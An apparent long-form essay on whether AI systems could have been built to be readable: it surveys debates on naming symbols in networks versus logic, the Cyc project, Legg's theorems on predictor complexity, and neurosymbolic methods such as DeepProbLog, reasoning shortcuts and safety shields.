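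Some philosophers think that structure is all there is to meaning. Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, holds that an expression's meaning for a thinker is its place in the network of that thinker's other expressions, including those that perception causes. It follows that no two people mean exactly the same thing by a word, and that they communicate by noticing and correcting misunderstandings. On this theory a program's symbols can have meaning without English names, but they need not mean what a doctor expects, because the doctor connects kidney disease with dialysis, biopsies and past patients, while in the program it is linked only to creatinine and drug A.

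### Wentworth's defence of neural networks

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, took the argument further in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. It begins with a Bayesian network of the kind Judea Pearl uses. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work, so a reader can tell which situation the network describes only from its labels.

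For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. To show that a neuron detects trees, researchers have to show that it responds reliably to trees. They have to do the same work for a node labelled "tree", because the label doesn't show that the node represents trees. He adds that we may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because it's obvious that we don't understand an unlabelled node, but a name like "sprinkler" makes us think we do.

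The last point is doubtful, because people also give misleading names to neural networks and to the tests used to evaluate them. Mitchell notes that the lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, said that the program "thought it would win" a match. By 2021 programs had beaten the human scores on a set of language tests called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and newspapers announced that computers understood language better than people. Mitchell argued that the tests measured only a very limited version of the abilities they were named after. Researchers who call a neuron a "tree detector" after looking at a few dozen pictures may also be giving it a misleading name.

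Some readers of Wentworth's post replied that people connect the symbols of a hand-written system to the world. The laboratory enters HighCreatinine only when a blood test exceeds an agreed level, and the doctor responds to Forbidden by withholding the drug. If someone renamed both symbols, an observer who compared the program's inputs with the blood tests would soon work out what G0820 meant. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly argues that an account of how a system manipulates symbols leaves out the steps that assign meaning to arbitrary tokens and later recover it.

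This tie depends on conventions that the program doesn't contain. A wiki page of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, distinguishes the formal meaning of published statements, which concerns all possible worlds, from their social meaning, which is what they say about this one. The page criticizes the standards for not specifying how a reader can tell which sets of definitions apply. A hospital that bought the drug program from another would have the same difficulty if their laboratories used different limits for "high".

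KidneyDisease is a harder case because no laboratory enters it and only Rule 3 can produce it. But anyone who reads the rules can see that "kidney disease" in this program means only high creatinine. This check exposes the misleading name in a minute, and it requires only that the inputs have known meanings. With a tree neuron, a long series of sums lies between the input pixels and the neuron, so reading the sums will not reveal what activates it. Wentworth's comparison is therefore fair when both systems start from pixels, but too strong when one starts from laboratory reports.

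One commenter suggested a case in between, a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. By Wentworth's definition it is not interpretable as a tree detector, since it doesn't reliably track trees. But anyone who reads the code can predict that it will miss bare trees in winter, and predicting failures is one of the main reasons people want transparency.

Hand-written names are also often wrong. Wentworth pointed out in the discussion that variables in ordinary programs drift away from what their names suggest, and that this causes many common bugs. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) adds that names are sometimes a program's only documentation, and that one developer's choice may not convey the intended meaning to another. But people can repair names by asking the author what they meant, or by changing KidneyDisease to HighCreatinine wherever it appears. They can also learn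 to choose better ones. In the 2021 study, judges preferred names that developers had chosen with the study's method by two to one. A neuron produced by training has no author who can explain what it was meant to represent. Wentworth agreed that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when a computer has generated the parts.

### Fewer parts to name

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, liked the post but objected to its title. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously more interpretable, even without labels. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either.

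The ratio is a thousand in both cases, so the difference that matters is whether people can finish the work. If a researcher needs a day to find out what one part represents, five parts would take a working week, 5,000 would take about 19 years, and a trillion would take nearly 4 billion years. Byrnes proposed a title with the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

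That is easier to defend than Wentworth's version, and it still counts against people who expect a large symbolic system to be readable just because it is symbolic. Wentworth's later work gives some reason to hope that finding names needn't always be slow. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) observes that children can learn roughly what a word means from a few examples, sometimes from one, so they must be choosing among few possible meanings. Someone naming an unlabelled variable might also have a short list of candidates, but only if the variable represents something people have a word for.

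### What survives the renaming

Lipton distinguishes between understanding a whole model, understanding its parts and understanding how its training method works. Renaming destroys decomposability, the ability to understand the parts. Lipton notes that some models with anonymous inputs also lack it. Readers can still understand the whole model, at least if it is a small program, because they can work through the renamed drug rules by hand and get the right tokens.

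The third, which Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, also survives. It means knowing what a training method will do, for example by proving that it always settles on a single solution. Nobody trained the drug rules, but CORELS, which found the four-line list for predicting arrests, would find the same list if someone scrambled the column names, because its search doesn't use them.

Renaming the terms leaves a result traceable but makes the trace less useful. Suppose a doctor who knows what line 5 means reports that it is false and Smith can safely take the drug. The trace narrows the fault to line 2, Rule 3 or Rule 2, which is much better than suspecting every weight in a network. But someone has to know what the tokens stand for to decide which of the three is wrong.

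Proofs also survive renaming. If the program provably never recommends drug A to a patient with high creatinine, the renamed program provably never recommends G0138 for anything that is G0820. The proof is just as good, but people need the original names to see the specification gap, because nobody can judge from the renamed specification whether it describes what the hospital wanted.

Readers can also misinterpret a model whose names are accurate. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If it is positive, a reader who looks only at that weight could conclude that vaccination causes flu.

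The naming argument is most damaging to symbolic systems that invent their own concepts. Barry Jacobsen could read the machine's soybean rules because people had already named the 35 properties of the plants. If a program had found its own useful properties in photographs of leaves, they would have had no names, and Jacobsen would have had to work out what each symbol meant, even if the rules were in perfect logic. Nobody could label a billion learned concepts by hand. Experimenters have since tested how well people understand rules with meaningless names, but only with small sets of rules.

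## The case that no readable system could have become capable

If no readable system could ever have held a conversation or recognized a face, then AI gave up nothing by abandoning logic for opaque methods that worked. People who believe no such system was possible usually point to Cyc, the longest attempt to build general intelligence out of readable statements. They also make other arguments, including one based on a theorem about how complex any good predictor has to be.

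### Forty years of Cyc

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down in logic the common knowledge that people leave unstated. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff found such facts by reading ordinary sentences and asking what the writer had taken for granted. For example, if a sentence describes someone leading a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet, readers know the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. The staff then made each fact as general as they could and checked it by hand. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing, would have taken on the order of 100 million statements.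 Instead, they used the biologists' classification and added one default rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Even with such rules, the work was immense. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Around 1990, Lenat expected that by about 1995 Cyc would know enough to learn the rest mainly by reading. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, so hiring more people was not an easy way to catch up. It is also hard to call a knowledge base of this size readable as a whole, since one person spending ten seconds on each rule would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read it once.

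### Expressive logic is slow

"Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but Swedes all have the same king and do not all have the same mother. A logic needs variables and words like "every" and "some" to express the difference. People also talk about what one government hopes another believes about a third. Lenat's team decided that only higher-order logic, which allows statements about other statements, could express all of this.

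General methods of inference are very slow in such a logic, so most builders of symbolic systems choose a simpler one that runs fast but can express less. The Cyc team kept the more expressive logic and spent years looking for a fast general method of inference. Lenat and Marcus concluded that such a method probably doesn't exist.

Cyc's team got around this problem by storing the same knowledge several times. One version is in the expressive logic, which people can read and write, and the others are in forms that suit particular fast procedures. For example, to find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on. One of Cyc's specialized reasoners works out all such chains in advance and then looks up the answer in one step. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations.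 Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort. Then the team noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. About ten years before his death in 2023, Lenat quietly turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

By McCarthy's grading, Cyc had the general facts of the fourth level but got its answers from special-purpose procedures, as programs at the second level do. This counts against logicist AI in the strict sense, since general deduction contributed almost nothing to the most determined attempt to use it. It counts less against transparency, because Cyc still recorded the facts and rules behind each answer. When Cyc was right but too slow, its team showed this record to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The experts'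 answers often became a new reasoner, and in those cases the readable record helped make Cyc more capable.

Nobody could survey in advance all the conclusions Cyc might reach, however clear each rule was. From what it already contained, it could derive tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step, and trillions of trillions in a few more.

### Tests that outsiders could not run

Outsiders have rarely been able to audit Cyc, even though its supporters value it because people can audit its answers. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, noted that the last extensive description of Cyc dated from 1990. By all reports, newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect, so any evaluation would need the company's help. Davis asked the team to publish a substantial collection of problems that Cyc could solve, because the number of published examples was "astonishingly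 small".

Cyc is also difficult to test for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Nearly everything in it is presumably true, so counting false statements would reveal little. How much common sense it lacks matters more, but nobody has a representative sample of common sense to compare it with. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether a wrong answer came from a missing fact, a weak inference method or a lack of time.

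Stephen Wolfram, whose company built a rival system for answering factual questions, never got to try Cyc. He recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat promised him access several times and finally admitted he was afraid Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus". Wolfram suspects that language models could now produce a great many of the statements that people typed into Cyc.

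There was at least one outside test, Project Halo, which in 2002 gave three teams, including Lenat's company Cycorp, six months to encode part of a chemistry syllabus and answer questions from a first-year college exam. The systems got between 30 and 50 per cent right. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* describes the results as comparable to people's, but encoding the 70 pages of material cost 10,000 dollars a page.

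Cyc's defenders think it achieved more than this record suggests. Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who still considered them the most advanced in the range of human thoughts they could express. Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the project who later went to Google, told Stanford Magazine in *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc had affected most people's lives. Its customers included the CIA and Goldman Sachs. In *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), a company licensed to sell Cyc described a system that would find patients for clinical studies and show doctors the reasoning behind each choice.

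Customers who pay for Cyc for 30 years presumably get something from it. Davis makes this point too, but adds that its significance is hard to judge without knowing how they use Cyc. Cyc's defenders have a better argument, which is that the project was small. About 50 people worked on it at a time, while most of the field looked for what Lenat and Marcus call a "free lunch". To show that every readable system would have failed, critics need a more general argument than one secretive company's failure to reach general intelligence.

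### Complexity that comes from the world

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that large networks are hard to read mainly because of what they have learned, not because they store it in matrices. A network trained on images develops detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. Language covers far more than images, since people can discuss anything that exists, might exist or could not exist. On this view, any model that matched GPT-4 at predicting human text would have to represent all this, and would be hard to understand at first whatever its parts were made of.

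1a3orn also thinks that matrices may be the most readable option that could work. Brains are made of huge numbers of simple connected units, and decades of effort on other designs produced nothing as general. An artificial network that copied the brain more closely would have units firing at different times, perhaps in physical hardware that engineers could not easily copy or read. A file of numbers that a computer multiplies in a fixed order is easier to study.

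The claim about human text is a prediction about systems nobody had built, and 1a3orn supports it mostly by calling it obvious. The text itself is a counterexample, since libraries contain most of the facts that a language model learns, and people can read them. But a library can't answer a question without a reader, and much of what the reader does is not in the books. Even Lenat and Marcus allow that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and Michie's experts had the same trouble describing complex skills. The argument from the world's complexity is therefore much stronger for skills like recognizing a cat than for facts like the colour of tyres.

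In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth writes that a short and beautiful program could probably learn the facts, so that nobody would have to write them down. But Wyeth thinks the program would turn into something like noise as it learned and modified itself. The code for training a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is already fairly simple, but the trained network is not. According to information theory, a file compressed as far as possible has no patterns left to exploit, so it looks random. If understanding the world means compressing it, a system that understands a great deal may look random too.

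That last step is unjustified, because compression doesn't always make things unreadable. Cyc's rule about biological groups replaced about 100 million statements and is easier to read than they would have been. Only a file with no redundancy left has to look like noise, and a capable system doesn't have to be compressed that far. Wyeth argues more convincingly that a short starting program may not improve safety much. Engineers know that a language model's initial training rewards it for predicting the next word, but they can't tell from this alone what the trained model will aim at. A simpler learning program could leave the same uncertainty.

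### What Yudkowsky wanted instead

Many of these arguments are replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is the best-known critic of what he calls "giant inscrutable matrices". He had also rejected symbolic AI, long before neural networks succeeded. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, summarizes Yudkowsky's post of November 2008 as saying that logical and neural systems are only two designs among many. Yudkowsky did not expect classical symbolic AI to produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He also scorned neural networks, which people had been promoting as a revolutionary idea for 30 years. He later gave deep learning much more credit for producing powerful and dangerous systems, but he still objects that nobody can read them.

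In a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Steven Byrnes asked whether a readable AI's source code would contain facts like "tires are usually black." If it did, people would have to write them in, along with everything else about a complicated world, and the code would become inscrutable anyway. If it didn't, the code would have to define a program that learns such facts for itself. That program might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 as inscrutable.

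When Byrnes put the question to other readers in August 2025, some replied that only the facts would be unreadable. They said people would know how the system represented its beliefs, changed them and chose actions, and could prove things about the whole system even if it had a billion concepts. Another reply was that the system's picture of the world could be as opaque as necessary, since a very capable system would understand things that people do not, but its values might be simple enough to read. Others agreed with Byrnes that inscrutability had always been inevitable. One recalled that in the 1990s, researchers in language and vision had found that linear algebra worked far better than collections of rules.

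The first two replies describe a system that keeps each concept in a known place and format. Present networks don't do this, so engineers don't know in advance where a network will keep the concept of a tyre. If a system did, they could look the concept up, though they would still have the problem of naming learned concepts. Making only the values readable would leave people less to read, but it has a similar difficulty. A value like "keep patients healthy" refers to patients and health, so people would have to find out what those terms mean in the unreadable part.

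### Legg's theorem

One commenter cited a mathematical result, also used by Wyeth, to support the claim that inscrutability was inevitable. The result concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the right predictions on every computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff devised an elegant method with this property, but no computer can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether there is an equally elegant method that a computer can carry out.

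Legg assumes that the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It counts as learning a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. The complexity of a sequence, written K(ω), is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. K(p) is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor p.

Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it completely. Take a simple one that predicts 0 for the first bit, and afterwards predicts that the next bit will be the same as the last. To defeat it, always write down the opposite of its prediction:

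```
Bits so far    Prediction    Next bit
(none)         0             1
1              1             0
10             0             1
101            1             0
```

The result is 1010…, which a child could continue. Someone could add a rule for alternating bits, but a different sequence would then defeat the improved predictor. Randomness doesn't help either, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor considers less likely, which keeps the predictor from doing noticeably better than a coin toss.

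The theorem follows in a few steps:

1. Take any predictor p, and let ω be the sequence in which every bit is the opposite of p's prediction.
2. A program can generate ω by running p, flipping its answer and feeding the result back in. The extra code has some fixed length c, so K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.
3. Since p gets every bit of ω wrong, it never learns ω.
4. Now suppose that p learns every sequence with complexity up to n. Then ω can't be one of them, so K(ω) > n.
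5. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

If n is a million bits and the extra code takes a thousand, the predictor needs more than 999,000 bits. No short program can learn everything up to a high level of complexity. This limit applies to both knowledge bases and neural networks.

However, a predictor needs this complexity only to learn *every* sequence up to that level. A program that always predicts 0 can learn sequences far more complex than itself if they end in an endless run of 0s. More importantly, Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first whose output matches the bits so far.

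Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* applies this to the physical world. By one estimate, the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, which is less than 2ⁿ for n above 400. So this short predictor could learn any sequence that the universe can generate, and the theorem's difficult cases may never occur. But the predictor needs too much computing time to run in the universe, and Hibbard leaves open whether one that could run there could learn as much.

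Legg partly anticipated this. Flipping a bit takes little computation, so a sequence that defeats a fast predictor is also fast to generate, and a version of the theorem still holds when complexity includes running time. But a predictor can then meet the requirement by running longer instead of containing more information. The theorem also doesn't determine how much computation or stored knowledge a real AI needs for the sequences it will actually encounter.

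### Complex does not mean disorganized

A capable system can be readable even when it has to be complex. An encyclopedia is very complex in Legg's sense, since no short program could generate all its facts, but people can read it because it has headings, an index and articles that make sense on their own. The theorem sets only a minimum length for a predictor. A predictor can be longer to make room for explanations, and the theorem doesn't limit how clearly someone can arrange it.

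Legg illustrates this with a predictor that he uses to show that the minimum is nearly achievable. To learn every sequence of complexity up to n, it stores one number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits produce output forever. Before each prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced at least one bit more than the sequence so far. It then takes the first whose output matches the sequence and predicts that program's next bit. Once the sequence is long enough, only the h programs that never stop producing output can get that far, so the predictor eventually settles on one that generates the sequence.

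When n is a million, this predictor is about a million bits long, and nearly all of that is h. The rest fits in the paragraph above. Every part has a clear meaning, including h, although no program can compute h for every n. Anyone can read the predictor and explain how it reached a result, but nobody could work out its predictions by hand. The predictor shows that a complex system can have readable parts. It would be useless in practice, though, so it doesn't show that a working AI could be both complex and readable.

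The better conclusion from Legg's theorem is that very general predictors need a lot of information. People can supply it by hand, as they did for Cyc, or a program can learn it from data. Writing Cyc by hand kept the information organized but took 2,000 person-years. Learning takes much less human labor, but ordinary training doesn't reward a network for storing what it learns in a form that people can follow. Labor and training incentives therefore made readability harder to achieve, which is a weaker claim than that it was impossible.

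### A limit on proof

Legg's second theorem concerns verifiability. Suppose a formal system could prove that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this of any predictor, and print that predictor. The program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus about 30 bits to record the number one million, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But by the first theorem, such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits, so no such proof exists.

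The same reasoning works for every n above some limit, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. More powerful predictors exist, but nobody can prove in that formal system that a particular program is one of them. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

This limit applies to any program, so AI did not acquire it by abandoning logic. It also concerns only proofs that a system is powerful. The proof that the drug program never recommends drug A to a patient with high creatinine doesn't depend on whether the program is good at medicine.

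Hibbard describes a debate between Legg and Yudkowsky about how much this distinction helps. Legg had a proof that people cannot prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. This is a good objection to anyone who promises a proof of good outcomes. But a proof that a program keeps its goals when it rewrites itself could still be useful, just as a proof about the drug program is useful even though a laboratory may send it the wrong result.

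### Restricting how systems are built

One reply to Byrnes approached the problem from computer security. Engineers usually make a complex artefact secure by restricting how they build it, rather than building it by any available method and trying to secure it afterwards. A programmer who writes a program in a suitable formal language, with proof in mind, can often prove important things about it quite easily, but may be unable to prove even simple things about an arbitrary program downloaded from elsewhere.

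The Collatz problem shows how hard it can be to prove something about even a simple procedure. The procedure takes any positive whole number and repeatedly applies one rule: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The problem is whether every starting number eventually reaches 1. The procedure fits in one line of code, but when the reply appeared in 2025, mathematicians had not settled the question despite much effort. A network with 175 billion weights might contain many calculations of this kind. An engineer who allowed only loops with a fixed maximum number of steps would at least know that every calculation ends.

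This is the best answer to the claim that opacity was inevitable, because it holds even if people can never read or verify an arbitrary trained network. It also explains why Legg's second theorem need not rule out capable systems that people can verify. Even if nobody can prove a property of every program of a certain kind, people can choose to build only programs for which they have a proof.

But it does not show that a restricted method could produce a capable system. Cyc accepted only statements that a person had written or checked, and it fell far short of its builders' hopes. Less severe restrictions might apply to how a system learns, or to the form in which it stores its concepts, and leave the concepts themselves to training. These restrictions would have to exclude the calculations that people can't analyse but keep whatever lets a network recognize a cat.

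## The case for joining neural networks to explicit logic

Nobody has managed to write rules that recognize a cat from pixels, but it's easy to write a rule for what a car should do when a cat runs into the road. Neurosymbolic AI therefore uses a neural network to interpret a photograph or a sentence, or to propose an action, and then uses explicit rules to determine what follows or to check the proposal. Supporters hope to keep the abilities of neural networks and regain some of the transparency of logic-based AI, since people could at least read the rules and see how the system applied them.

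*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls joining neural networks to explicit logic the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) gives a more practical reason. Rudin's advice to choose an interpretable model over an opaque one doesn't help a benefits office that has to read letters, because no decision tree can replace a language model for that task. But the office could use a language model to read the letters and a more transparent system to decide the claims.

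Explicit rules can also reduce the amount of training data a system needs. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao describes a hybrid system that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network recognizes the objects, and a symbolic program works out their relationships. Mao says a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many.

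### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog is a programming language in which neural networks supply some of the facts in a logic program. A relation whose probability comes from a network is called a *neural predicate*. The standard example is a program that adds two handwritten digits, which takes one network and one rule (∧ means "and"):

```
Network   digit(x, d)     gives a probability for each d from 0 to 9
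Rule      digit(x, a) ∧ digit(y, b) → sum(x, y, a + b)
```

Suppose the network reads the first image as 3 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1, and the second as 4 with probability 0.8 or 2 with probability 0.2. The program treats the two readings as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities, and then it applies the rule to each pair:

```
First   Second   Probability           Sum
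3       4        0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72      7
3       2        0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18      5
5       4        0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08      9
5       2        0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02      7
```

Two of the pairs add up to 7, so the probability of 7 is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A reader can see where that number comes from. If they see a 5 in the first image, they can correct the reading and run the rule again, which makes 9 the most likely sum.

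Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general formula. If c is a possible reading of the input x, and K is the set of rules, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c from which K implies y.

An answer that no reading supports gets a probability of zero, so the program never gives it.

The addition rule lets the network learn to read digits from labels that give only their sum. Suppose these two images are labelled only with the sum 7. The reading "3 and 4" accounts for 0.72 of the 0.74 probability of that sum, or 97 per cent, so training mostly pushes the network towards reading the first image as 3 and the second as 4.

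The trace doesn't explain why the network identified a 3. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make this point about all such systems in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper that came out of an October workshop. They think these systems can usually be considered interpretable by design, but only if the reasoning is not too complex and the network's symbols have the meanings the rules require. Experiments have shown that the second condition can fail badly.

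### When the network learns the wrong concepts

A *reasoning shortcut* occurs when a system gets the right answers and satisfies its rules by attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a system is given three images of digits and only the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. Its network can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

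Shortcuts can also arise when the training data include the sums. Suppose the only two examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would remove every shortcut. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and then only one reading fits for each of the other three digits.

More data doesn't always help, though. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other will always stop at the right time, so even training data that include every combination of the two won't reveal the mistake. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its trace will list a red light as the reason.

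Now suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on, even though the logic works as intended. Engineers could have proved that the ambulance always stops when the symbol Pedestrian is true, but the proof would cover only what the network had learned to label as a pedestrian. This is a more dangerous form of the naming problem, because people choose the name when they write the rule and training then determines what it refers to.

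Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured shortcuts on an addition task designed to provoke them. The training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and never combined an even digit with an odd one. The even pairs were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. A network can get all of these sums right while misreading every even digit:

```
True digit     0   2   4   6   8
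Read as        1   3   5   5   7

0 + 6 = 6      read as 1 + 5
2 + 8 = 10     read as 3 + 7
4 + 6 = 10     read as 5 + 5
4 + 8 = 12     read as 5 + 7
```

DeepProbLog got 87 per cent of sums right but only 8 per cent of digits. A second method, semantic loss, penalizes the network during training when its outputs break the rules. It got 99 per cent of sums right but also only 8 per cent of digits, so it would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who tested only the sums.

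These rates don't measure how common shortcuts are in practice. If the training data include all 100 pairs, and the same network reads each image separately, addition has no shortcuts. Two 3s have to add up to 6, for example, so the network has to read a 3 as a 3. Marconato and colleagues say that it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but researchers have found them in many of the field's standard tests. They also point out that shortcuts are harmless if people only want accurate answers that obey the rules, but not if people rely on the explanations or use the network for something else, which are two of the main reasons for wanting explicit concepts.

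The most direct remedy is to label some examples of the concepts themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia used one labelled image of each digit. Their network represents every image as a point in a mathematical space and classifies a new image as the digit whose labelled example is nearest. With this change, DeepProbLog classified 97 per cent of digits correctly. The labels alone were not enough to achieve this. An ordinary network that was first trained on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies, and then on the sums classified only 64 per cent correctly.

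This remedy works much less well when some concepts have no labelled example. On a task with coloured shapes, the score for recognizing concepts, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. On real driving scenes, 126 labelled images raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.16. The driving data are also difficult because people labelled only the reasons for the car's action. In one picture, pedestrians crossing the road have no label because the car had stopped for a red light, so a network that learned these labels perfectly still wouldn't report every pedestrian.

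Other researchers have changed how the rules guide training. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix, and conclude that how a system connects its rules to its network matters greatly. People can also look for the problem before training. One tool estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how to determine whether a set of constraints allows any, and how much computation that takes. After training, engineers can compare several networks that all give the right answers. If the networks disagree about the digits, at least one has learned a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule shortcuts out, because the networks may all have learned the same one.

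### The cost of exact answers

Two images give 100 possible pairs of digits, but ten images give ten billion combinations. For addition, the program can avoid checking them all by adding the images one at a time and keeping only the probability of each running total. Ten digits can add up to at most 90, so this takes about 4,000 multiplications.

DeepProbLog looks for savings of this kind automatically by compiling the rules into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that reuses partial results. But some sets of rules offer few savings, and then the circuit can grow exponentially. In general, the problem is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, for which nobody knows a fast method that always works.

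Approximate methods are often good enough. Some algorithms calculate a lower and an upper bound on a probability and gradually narrow the gap. To find out whether 7 is more likely than not, such a program can stop after the first line of the digit table, because 0.72 is already more than half. Marra and colleagues also describe a protein design system that was trained with approximations but uses an exact solver to choose the final design. Its training data included samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. They reject the common claim that neurosymbolic AI can't scale, but accept that approximation can weaken its guarantees. An approximation that leaves out a reading with a probability of 0.02 hardly matters when adding digits, but it could matter a lot if that reading is a child on the road.

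### Shields

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a network proposes against a formal specification and blocks or changes any action that would violate it. A shield enforces a rule every time, while a network that was only penalized for breaking the rule during training may still break it in a new situation.

In the hospital, a network trained on past cases might propose drug A for Smith. The shield looks up Smith's creatinine, finds that it is high, blocks the drug and refers the case to a doctor. Whatever the network has learned, the program as a whole will never recommend drug A to a patient whose recorded creatinine is high, and proving this doesn't require understanding the network's weights.

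A shield for a moving vehicle also has to look ahead. Suppose a car must never enter a crossing while a pedestrian is on it:

1. Engineers write this requirement as a formal specification.
2. They describe how the car moves. Say it can always brake at 5 metres per second squared.
3. A program calculates when the car can still stop in time. At a speed of v metres per second it needs v²/10 metres, so at 20 metres per second it needs 40.
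4. On the road, the shield compares each proposed action with these results. If accelerating would leave too little room to stop, it brakes instead.

Without the third step, the shield might intervene only when the car was a metre from the crossing. Looking further ahead or tracking more vehicles can require much more computation. Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that a network can learn to avoid people by trial and error without hitting anyone.

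The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. The car may brake more slowly on ice, or its detector may miss the pedestrian. The hospital's shield gets creatinine values directly from the laboratory, so it doesn't depend on a network's perception, but it will still fail to protect the frail patient with normal creatinine. A rule that is too strict can also cause harm. A shield that blocked drug A for everyone would protect every patient's kidneys from the drug but leave some infections untreated.

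Shields restore more verifiability than transparency. The doctor can read why the shield blocked drug A, but not why the network proposed it.

### Translating text into logic

In a third design, a language model translates text into logical formulas, and a solver, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from premises, does the reasoning. The model may then translate the result back into English. Researchers call the translation into formulas *autoformalization*. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that solvers are reliable and people can follow their reasoning, but that solvers need input in a precise logical format. Cyc's staff spent decades producing such input by hand.

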